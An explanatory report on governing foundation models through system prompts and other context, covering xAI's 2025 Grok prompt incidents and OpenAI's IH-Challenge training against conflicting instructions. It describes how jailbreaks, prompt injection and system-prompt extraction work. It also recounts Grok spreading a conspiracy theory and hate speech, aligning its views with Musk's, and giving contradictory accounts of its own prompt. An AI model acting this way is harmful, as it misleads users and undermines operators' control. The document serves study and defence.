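# Steering and constraining foundation models with external context

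## What external context is and how it can govern a model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Someone who later wants different behaviour can either train the model further, which changes the weights, or keep the weights and change the external context. External context is whatever comes from outside the weights when the model runs, such as instructions, documents, worked examples, output formats and rules. Nearly every product that uses a foundation model relies on it. With different external context, a bank's help assistant and a programmer's coding assistant can behave very differently while running on identical weights.

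Context is easy to write and quick to change, and much of it is ordinary prose that anyone can read. However, it controls a model less strictly than program code controls a computer. Because of how these models generate text, a sentence in the input makes some outputs more likely and others less likely.

### Tokens, weights and sampling

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Developers commonly choose these tokens by byte-pair encoding, which Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate in *Large Language Models* with a toy alphabet. In the string abcababc, the most common neighbouring pair is ab, so the procedure adds a new symbol d to stand for ab, and the string becomes dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has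 grown from three to five. On a large collection of English text, the same procedure expands a vocabulary of roughly a hundred characters to one on the order of ten thousand tokens, and most common words become single tokens. Rarer words stay in pieces; *Context Collapse* (2026) lists un, der and stand as typical fragments.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The usual notation is p(next token | context), where the bar means "given". Suppose a visitor asks a town library's assistant whether the library is open on Sunday. With nothing else in the context, the model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.55, "No" 0.25, and all other tokens, such as "It" and "Most", a combined 0.20. Software picks one token and appends it to the sequence, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the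 model produces a special end token.

The software can take the most probable token every time or draw one at random according to the probabilities; *AdaSD* (2025) describes both methods. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Users cannot always adjust it. *Claude Fable 5*, AWS's documentation for an Anthropic model, states that the temperature must be 1.0 or unset. With random draws, the same context can produce different outputs on two runs, so any claim that a model follows a rule is a claim about how often it does so.

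For a whole output, the probabilities multiply. Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write this as

$$P_\theta(Y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C)$$

Here C is the context, Y is the output, consisting of tokens y₁ to y_T, y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before y_t, and θ is the model's weights. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 0.8 given the first, the two-token output has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

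The formula helps distinguish the ways to change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes θ for every later use of that copy of the model. Supplying context changes C for a single run and leaves θ unchanged. Activation steering edits the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way from C to the probabilities, leaving both θ and C unchanged. Software can also restrict which token it picks after the network has computed the probabilities.

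Changing C alone can greatly affect a model's performance. In an early experiment that Mei and colleagues cite, adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

### What a context contains

C has a maximum length, the context window. Anthropic's developer page *Context windows* counts nearly everything towards it: standing instructions, every earlier message, documents, images, descriptions of tools and their results, and the output the model is producing. Anthropic's current models hold up to a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. The model carries nothing over from one turn to the next, so the application sends the whole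 conversation again each time. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot".

Three kinds of context matter most for governing a model. Task instructions define what the model should do. For example, the library's assistant should answer visitors' questions and pass complaints to staff. Domain knowledge gives the model facts to work from, such as the page of opening hours. Structural limits restrict the output's form or the model's actions. For example, the answer must be "Yes" or "No", or the assistant may look up a book but not cancel a membership.

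A model needs external knowledge because it otherwise relies on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can state without a source. That knowledge stops at some date and excludes most private documents. The standard remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. For each question, software searches a collection of documents, copies the best-matching passages into the context, and then has the model answer. The quality of the search limits the quality of the answer. Bousetouane notes in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) that the passages may be stale, irrelevant or planted by an adversary, and that adding more of them can dilute the useful ones.

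### Written rules and enforced constraints

Any of these items can act on the model as a written rule, which the model reads as text and can fail to follow, or as an enforced constraint, which software around the model applies regardless of what the model would otherwise output.

Adding "Answer only Yes or No" to the library assistant's context might change the probabilities to 0.66 for "Yes", 0.32 for "No" and 0.02 for everything else. The instruction works well, but about 20 of every 1,000 answers would still break the format. If the software also blocks every token except "Yes" and "No", the remaining 0.02 drops to zero, the other two probabilities rescale to about 0.67 and 0.33, and no answer can break the format.

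But if the library is closed on Sundays, the enforced version gives a correctly formatted wrong answer two times in three. Software can enforce only rules it can check, such as a format, a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients. Rules that require judgment, such as "be tactful" or "refer serious complaints to staff", are much harder to check, so they mostly stay in prose.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that clear rules offer transparency and predictability and make violations easier to spot. But they add that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and can lead to bad results when followed rigidly. If a rule is only stated in prose, a model can depart from it when it plainly gives the wrong result. Enforcement removes that option, which makes the problem of rigidity worse.

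Choosing which limits to impose is a design task of its own, but work on context has mostly focused on supplying knowledge. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the Australian research agency CSIRO, starts with the domain's constraints, which come from its laws, the organisation's procedures, professional judgement and the limits of the technology. Designers ask whether each constraint is written down, whether it may change during the work, and whether it is hard (mandatory) or soft (guidance that admits exceptions). The answers help them decide whether to give the constraint to the model as guidance, enforce it in software, or check the finished output against it. (Checking the output enforces the constraint only if a failed check stops the output.) Xu and colleagues acknowledge that putting a constraint into the context does not always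 ensure that the model satisfies it.

In one of their three case studies, an audit office wanted to predict which of 128 local councils were heading for financial distress. The first round of modelling showed that the office's criteria did not distinguish a short-term lack of cash from long-term unsustainability. The auditors revised the criteria, and the second round agreed better with their judgement, but it also had additional data. None of the three cases compares the system with one that received the knowledge without the constraints. The proposal is persuasive as a way of finding out what the rules are, but how much it improves a model's behaviour is still unknown.

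### Control and inspectability

Context controls a model's behaviour if changing the context changes the behaviour in the intended way. Researchers can test this by changing one item in the context while keeping the weights, the request and the rest of the context the same. They run both versions many times, because sampling makes any single run weak evidence, and compare how often the behaviour appears. If the library's page changes from "closed Sunday" to "open Sunday" and the share of "No" answers falls from 97% to 3%, the page controls the answer. A fall to 60% would show partial control. If the assistant also started reciting the Sunday hours to people who had asked about parking, the edit would have changed its behaviour in an unintended way.

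Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark that accounts for this last problem. They added a prompt describing a target trait, such as enthusiasm, to the input of three small open models. Another model scored each response from 0 to 4 for the trait, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3/(1/a + 1/b + 1/c), so one low score pulls it down. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2. One of the models, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, scored 0.81 without the prompt and 3.10 with it. The score stayed near 3 even for targets as narrow as using the word "hooray", where activation steering scored much lower. The models were small and several generations old, and the experiment didn't include attempts to talk them out of the trait.

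Bousetouane's study, from a company that sells agent evaluation, makes larger changes to the context. It keeps the model fixed and compares a poor context, a structured one and a hardened one. It reports that better grounding goes with fewer invented facts, and stronger guardrails with more resistance to manipulation. The weakest context can be the cheapest per call and still produce the most dangerous behaviour. But several parts of the context improve together at each step, so it is hard to attribute the results to any one of them. The results are good evidence that context as a whole matters, but weaker evidence that a single item in it can control the model's behaviour.

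An item can also pass the test with cooperative users but fail when someone tries to defeat it. Testing for this means adding the opponent's text to both versions and checking whether the item still makes the same difference.

Inspectability, which is separate from control, is how well a person can tell from the context and the output why the model behaved as it did. The library can have either one without the other. Suppose its staff replace the assistant's page of opening hours with three hundred old enquiries and their replies. When they swap in another branch's enquiries, the answers change to suit that branch, so the staff have control. But when the assistant tells a visitor that the reading room closes at four, nobody can easily tell which enquiry was responsible, or whether the closing time came from the model's weights.

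Now suppose that the staff go back to a single page and add that the library will open on 25 December. The assistant keeps answering that it will be closed, and explains each time that it takes the entry for a mistake because public libraries close at Christmas. Everyone can see what has happened, and the edit has had no effect. (This assumes that the stated reason is the real one. A model generates its explanations by the same sampling as the rest of its output, so they need testing too.)

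A person who reads the system prompt therefore learns what the operator asked for, but not what the model did with it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with classical statistical models, in which an explicit formula maps the context to the parameters and an analyst can read off the effect. Prompting and retrieval adapt a foundation model implicitly, without such a formula. Yao and colleagues expect that people will need new tools to interpret and constrain this adaptation.

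### Who can write into a context

In the library example, the staff wrote everything except the visitor's question, but most real contexts have more authors. Applications send a model its context as a series of messages, each with a role that marks where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), an early version of the company's public document on how its models should behave, lists "platform" for messages from OpenAI, "developer" (formerly "system") for those from the maker of the application, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model's own output. The application, not the model, sets each role. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the provider or the operator (the business that builds a product on the model) places before the conversation.

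Those who write a model's context can want incompatible things. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply, and Askell and Carlsmith name Anthropic, operators and users as the parties whose instructions should carry weight. The ranking is also a kind of written rule. The model receives a role label as extra tokens in its input, and the label affects which instructions the model follows only to the extent that the developer has trained it to rank instructions by source.

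The context can also contain text from people who hold no rank at all. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as search, email or a code runner. The context describes the available tools, the model generates a request to use one, software executes the request, and the result goes into the context before the model continues. Each result may contain text by a stranger, such as whoever wrote the web page, sent the email or filed the bug report. The 2024 Model Spec, as quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, includes a rule that the model should treat any instructions inside quoted text, attachments or tool outputs as information and should not obey them by default.

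This division of authorship gives rise to two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes input designed to make the model break the provider's or operator's rules. In a prompt injection, someone tries to divert the model from its task by hiding instructions in material it processes. The user is often the victim of a prompt injection. For example, someone who asks an agent to summarise a web page may never see the instructions in that page for the agent to do something else.

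Labels, delimiters and reminders that retrieved text is only data help against injection, but Bousetouane cautions that separation by text "is not a complete security boundary". Trusted and hostile instructions share a context window and pass through the same computation, and both shift p(next token | context). Access controls and other limits outside the model therefore still have a role. For example, text on a web page cannot make an agent send email if none of the agent's tools can send it.

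## Grok's system prompt: how edits changed a public chatbot in 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which now uses the name SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026). Users of the social network X call Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, and it replies publicly. Three times between February and July 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt altered those replies, and xAI later disowned each change.

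The February edit suppressed Grok's answers naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee for the edit, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025).

### May 2025: an edit about South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. One user who asked about the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer received an explanation of the theory and of an anti-apartheid song. Grok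 also brought up the theory when another user asked about a picture of a dog, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI restored the earlier prompt and called the edit an "unauthorized modification". An xAI employee made the change, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial...* (2025), but the company did not name the employee.

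xAI did not quote the added text in its statement either. Grok's accounts of it conflict. In one reply, quoted by SpaceDaily, Grok attributed the topic to an instruction from "my creators at xAI". In another, quoted by eWeek, it denied any such programming. A supposed copy of the temporary prompt also circulated, but it too came from Grok's output. A model can reproduce its system prompt, since the text is in its context, but it can also generate a plausible fake.

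How well the edit controlled the model depends on the missing text. If it was an instruction for answering questions about South Africa, the baseball answer was an unintended side effect. If it was an instruction to raise the subject everywhere, Grok was following it. Either way, the edit very probably caused the replies, because they began after it and stopped within hours, and South Africa is very unlikely to come up by coincidence in an answer about baseball.

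The evidence that the edit caused another episode is weaker. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, describing it as a number from "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests that the edit had instructed Grok to distrust mainstream narratives and that Grok applied this too widely. But the ordinary prompt may also have contributed. xAI published it soon afterwards, and it included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

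### July 2025: sixteen hours of old instructions

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI revised Grok's public prompt to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek (2025) at the fact-checking site PolitiFact. xAI removed that line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

Meanwhile, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to software upstream of the bot had begun adding eleven outdated instructions to its prompt. A Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces xAI's technical account. Over the following hours, Grok used antisemitic tropes in its replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that some replies contained Nazi references that no user had prompted. xAI's staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July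 and switched off the bot on X at 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later.

To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, meaning that it removed parts of the added text and watched what changed. It blamed three instructions:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post already said.

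According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. The company deleted the added block and reran simulations of the threads that had triggered the bad replies.

This is better causal evidence than the before-and-after comparison from May, because xAI varied the text while investigating a known failure. But in its statement, xAI didn't report success rates or the number of runs, or say whether any of the three lines was enough by itself. Outsiders also can't separate the effect of the added block from that of the "politically incorrect" line in the public prompt, because xAI removed both on the same day.

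### What the prompt text leaves unexplained

xAI attributed the July failure to a code path and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. Blaming code is compatible with blaming the prompt. The code determined which text entered the context, and the text then changed the replies.

Ruling out the model as a cause is harder to justify. None of the eleven instructions mentions Jews, Hitler or any extremist view. Some of that material came from users' posts, which the second instruction told Grok to mirror. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The rest must have come from what the model had learned. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. The same three lines might have made another model merely rude. xAI could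 have checked this by giving them to several models, but it didn't mention such a test in its statement.

Some of Grok's behaviour changed without any visible change to its prompt. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or some adjustment of output probabilities. The xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

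A week after the July shutdown, xAI described two more faults, this time in its new model Grok 4, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). When asked "What do you think?", the model searched for what Musk or xAI had said, to align itself with the company. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, which brought output from the earlier failure into its context. xAI adjusted the prompts to stop both faults. The changes may well have worked, but someone who had read only the earlier prompt would probably not have predicted either fault.

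### Who may edit the prompt

The software sends the same prompt with every conversation, so one edit affects every user of that product from the next reply onwards. Undoing an edit can be just as quick. The edit doesn't affect products that don't use that prompt. In July, xAI's other services ran on Grok models without the added lines, and xAI says they were unaffected.

This speed makes it important to control who can edit the text. xAI says that it evaluates each new Grok model before connecting it to the bot, and then tests the two together. The May edit did not get comparable scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI promised to add further checks on employees, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publish its prompts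 on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Less than two months later, the July incident exposed a gap in those reforms. The harmful text arrived through a software update, so a reviewer who checked only edits to the prompt file would have missed it. Reviewers would have to check the whole context as the software assembles it, just before the model receives it. After the May incident, DiResta proposed in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* that companies disclose when they manually adjust a model's behaviour in response to news, regulators or executives, and that they keep audit trails for outputs. An audit trail that recorded the exact prompt behind each reply would have covered both incidents.

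### How far publication helps

Anyone who obtains a system prompt can read its rules without technical training, which is not true of a change to the weights. Publishing the prompt lets everyone read those rules, provided that the published text is the text in use. In July the two differed, and Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts without finding the line about offending politically correct people. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would help only if the automatic copy included text that other software adds later.

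xAI's collection also had gaps of a more ordinary kind. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was leaking the instructions for characters such as a therapist, a romantic companion and a "crazy conspiracist". Readers learned about these from a leak, though xAI had promised to publish its prompts.

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps earlier, in August 2024, without a scandal prompting it to do so. The first batch covered three models (Willison, 2024), and the company promised to log later changes. One early instruction told Claude to avoid stereotyping, including of majority groups, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models' behavior*. Readers can't tell from that instruction what Claude will count as a stereotype.

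Anthropic's disclosure is also partial, but the company is open about the limits. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, which the apps use in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions, and the published updates don't apply to developers who use Claude through its API. xAI has published prompts for a wider range of products, including the bot on X. Neither company gives outsiders a way to confirm that a given reply came from a given published prompt.

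The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI disclosed the system prompts of their leading models. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

In January 2026, Grok's published rules became part of a new scandal over sexualised images of real people. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* found that the safety rules on GitHub prohibited help with child sexual abuse material, but also instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and not to make worst-case assumptions without evidence. xAI had last updated the rules two months earlier. The wording had been public since then, but this had not led the company to fix it.

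Publication of the system prompt later helped Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, who is suing xAI over sexualised images that Grok made of her. The prompt is central to her claim, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Her lawyers cite an instruction that Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". They drew on publicly posted instructions, according to AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk's xAI says chatbot added own fake abusive content*.

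The prompts also told Grok not to assist users "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity", as GDN Online reports, so the case depends partly on how the model combined a permission with a prohibition. The claim also alleges that xAI weakened its safety filters and that Grok added elements no user had requested. If so, the wording of the prompt is only part of the cause. In the United States, two state attorneys general have sued several of Musk's companies over such images. Their suits target "spicy mode", a product feature that they allege xAI built to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

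### Disclosure rules for government buyers

Two weeks after the July incident, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, but the order also accepts specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, so a vendor can comply without disclosing its prompt.

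Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the guidance that followed, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also request system prompts, among other items, if they decide that their planned use calls for more information. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

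Individual agencies are now turning the guidance into contract terms. A clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to provide, on request, "information sufficient to describe" the system prompts that materially affect a model's behaviour, which a summary might satisfy. In June 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, released for comment a draft clause that exempts trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for AI is firmer. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to include the system prompt itself in a report on each model, as the Future of Life Institute notes, but this does not make the prompt public.

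The Energy Department's clause also requires advance written notice of material changes to a model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation. System prompts are not on that list, and the clause lists them separately from safety policies elsewhere, so a contractor could argue that a prompt edit needs no notice. Adding them would not have given warning of either of Grok's worst failures, because xAI could not have given advance notice of changes that it says it never intended to make.

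## IH-Challenge: training a model to rank instructions by source

Musk complained that Grok gave in too easily to its users. Careful wording of the system prompt cannot fully solve this problem, because other text in the context can contradict the prompt. OpenAI trains its models to settle such conflicts by source, following the chain of command in its Model Spec. System messages, which come from OpenAI, rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, and tool outputs. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. In March 2026, OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a set of training tasks meant to make models follow this hierarchy.

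OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates the ranking with a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer, and a student asks for just the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. The model should follow the developer's instruction, for example by factoring the equation and asking which value of x makes it zero, rather than reply "x = -1" as the student asked.

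### Where the ranking came from

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine, because text from a stranger's web page could carry as much authority as text from the application's developer. Their ranking had three levels (system, user and tool), and OpenAI later added the developer level.

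A model should still follow a low-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If the system message sets up a car-selling bot, the model should comply with a user's request to speak Spanish. It should ignore a demand to sell a car for $1, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to reply as it would to the whole request. For incompatible instructions, they trained it to reply as if it had never seen the incompatible text.

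Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks, which they had left out of the training data, improved by more than 30%. Describing the ranking in the system prompt worked far less well. The trained model also refused more often on two sets of harmless requests that looked suspicious. Wallace and colleagues expected that strong attacks would still succeed. In July 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini, which had this protection, and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary", as Willison (2024) reported.

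### The formal rule

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, the paper that accompanies the dataset, express the ranking as an operation on sets of replies. Call the set of all possible replies R₀. Number the roles from the top, and let Sᵢ contain the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. The replies still allowed after role i are then

$$R_i = R_{i-1} \cap S_i \quad \text{when at least one reply is in both sets}$$

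$$R_i = R_{i-1} \quad \text{when none is}$$

The symbol ∩ denotes the replies that belong to both sets. Each role's instructions narrow the set of replies left for the roles below it. If a role's instructions would leave no replies, the rule skips that role.

In the library assistant example, the system message forbids giving out staff phone numbers, the library's developer message requires English, and a visitor asks for a one-sentence answer in French. There are eight kinds of reply, depending on whether the reply contains a phone number, whether it is in English or French, and whether it is one sentence or longer. The system message allows four of these, and the developer message narrows them to two, both in English and without a number, one short and one long. Neither is in French, so the rule skips both of the visitor's instructions. Both English kinds remain allowed, including the long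 one, although a single English sentence would have met every instruction except the one about French.

As written, the rule discards everything a role said even when only one of its instructions conflicts with a higher-priority one. If the visitor's question counts as an instruction, the rule discards that too, and would permit an English essay on the history of the building. Guo and colleagues almost certainly don't intend this. In their prose, they write only that the "conflicting lower-priority instructions" are ignored. The obvious repair is to give each instruction its own set, so that the request for French is discarded while the length limit and the question still apply. The repaired rule would also need an order within each role, because a user can contradict themselves. A prompt in the paper's appendix provides one, in which the later of two equally ranked instructions takes priority.

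Other researchers already work at the level of single instructions. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) define an instruction as active if no conflicting instruction of higher rank overrides it. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split the context into single instructions, use a language model to find contradictory pairs, and have a solver choose the compatible set with the highest total weight, where each instruction's weight depends on its rank. Suppose the system demands English and the user asks for one sentence in French. With weights of 100 for the system and 10 for the user, English plus one sentence scores 110 and French plus one sentence scores 20, so the solver keeps English and the length limit.

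Checking instructions in pairs can miss conflicts that the set rule catches. For example, "use exactly two words", "include the word open" and "include the words Sunday and noon" are compatible two at a time but impossible to follow together, so a pairwise detector would pass all three.

### Simple tasks, hostile messages

Nobody can list every reply that satisfies a paragraph of English, so the formula serves as a definition, and the model learns the ranking from graded examples. Each IH-Challenge task has a higher-ranked message, an empty slot for a lower-ranked one, and a short Python program that grades the reply. The higher-ranked message might require the word "kiwi", demand valid JSON (a structured data format) or forbid revealing a PIN. Some tasks combine two to six such constraints. Others require the model to process the next message by strict rules, such as labelling it as an upward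 or downward market trend according to the words it contains.

The tasks are deliberately easy. If a model fails a hard task, the grade doesn't show whether the model misranked the instructions or was unable to do the task.

Guo and colleagues use code for grading because language models make mistakes as judges. In one example, the system message asks for a sentiment label in lower case, and an attacker's lower-ranked message asks for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the judge declared the attacker the winner. Code avoids such errors, but it can't grade tasks that need judgement, so the training set contains no such tasks.

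A second model, the attacker, fills the empty slot. It has no safety guardrails, and its weights are frozen. It drafts a conflicting message, tries it on the current version of the model in training, checks whether the reply passes, and revises the draft, up to a fixed number of attempts. The model in training then produces several replies to the final message, and reinforcement learning makes the passing replies more likely. Because the attacker tests against the latest version, its messages have to become harder to resist as training goes on.

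A model could do well in this set-up by refusing every request, since it would then never reveal a PIN. A fourth family of tasks therefore penalises needless refusal. In one example, the system message contains a secret PIN and the user asks for a made-up four-digit number for testing. The attacker rewrites this harmless request to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses.

Guo and colleagues also trained a version without this family. Judged on robustness alone, it would have looked slightly better, averaging 95.7% against 94.1%. But it was the worse model, because its score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and its helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

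The graders don't settle the question about the formula, because in a conflict task they check only whether the model followed the higher-ranked instruction. A model that answered in English and ignored the visitor's length limit would earn full reward.

### Results for GPT-5-Mini

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini, a smaller model in its GPT-5 series, and named the result GPT-5-Mini-R. The table gives percentages in every row but the last. Higher is better except for unsafe replies.

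| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 robustness benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Resistance to adaptive human testers | 63.8 | 88.2 |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84 | 95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83 | 95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86 | 86 |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's own fixed set | 44 | 100 |
| Prompt injection, CyberSecEval 2 | 88 | 91 |
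| Unsafe replies | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Chat replies preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score (not a percentage) | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The most demanding of these tests used human attackers. OpenAI hired 127 people and let them revise their attacks after seeing the model's replies. Testers who broke the same model on the same type of task split a bounty, usually $510. They succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against GPT-5-Mini, after an average of 33 attempts, and in 11.7% against the trained model, after an average of 52. When a second copy of the trained model checked each reply before release, the success rate fell to 7.1%.

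These rates describe one person's chance of success, but a public product faces many people. Most combinations of model and task type had 17 testers. If each had an independent 11.7% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.883¹⁷, or about 88%. The true figure is probably lower because some tasks are much harder than others, but it's still far above 11.7%. The tasks also came from IH-Challenge, so the model had trained on the same kinds of rule.

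The improvement in safety depends on what the operator writes in the system prompt. OpenAI added a policy for each category of disallowed content to the system prompt and tested the model on difficult conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic. With the policy in place, the trained model gave unsafe replies 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5-Mini, without becoming less helpful. IH-Challenge contains no such safety tasks, so this result is the best evidence in the paper that the training generalizes beyond its own tasks.

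The injection results are harder to interpret. The perfect score was on a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI built, while the gain on CyberSecEval 2, a published benchmark, was three points.

The model got worse at ordinary chat after training. OpenAI lists both declines under the heading "No capability regressions", while Guo and colleagues more accurately call them slight regressions. The cause is unclear. The score on a separate test of needless refusal barely changed, from 91% to 90%, so there is little sign that extra refusals were responsible.

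Training did not improve how the model handled conflicts between system and developer messages, and the paper doesn't explain why. System messages contain OpenAI's rules and developer messages contain those of a business that builds on its model, so a failure means that the business has overridden OpenAI. The model scored 86% on these conflicts, so it failed about one test in seven.

### A kind of conflict missing from the training

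IH-Challenge covers conflicts between two constraints and between a constraint and a goal. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* that it has no cases in which two sources set the model entirely different goals. They built 9,544 such cases from pairs of text-processing instructions. In one, the system message contains an instruction to wrap the user's message in tags, and the user's message contains an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. A correct reply wraps the user's instruction in tags without carrying it out.

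Chen and colleagues measure resistance by dividing a model's score on a task with conflicting instructions by its score on the same task without the conflict. Training on the puzzles raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it, averaged over four benchmarks of different tasks. Adding the puzzles to part of an existing NVIDIA training set raised it by 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with training on that part alone. Chen and colleagues did not add the puzzles to IH-Challenge, so it is unknown whether GPT-5-Mini-R would benefit.

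### How other models rank their instructions

OpenAI ran its own tests on one small model. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin of the security company HiddenLayer, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system's rule over a user's conflicting instruction 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over conflicting text in a tool's output only 69.6% of the time. Without a conflict they succeeded in more than 96% of cases, so most failures come from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

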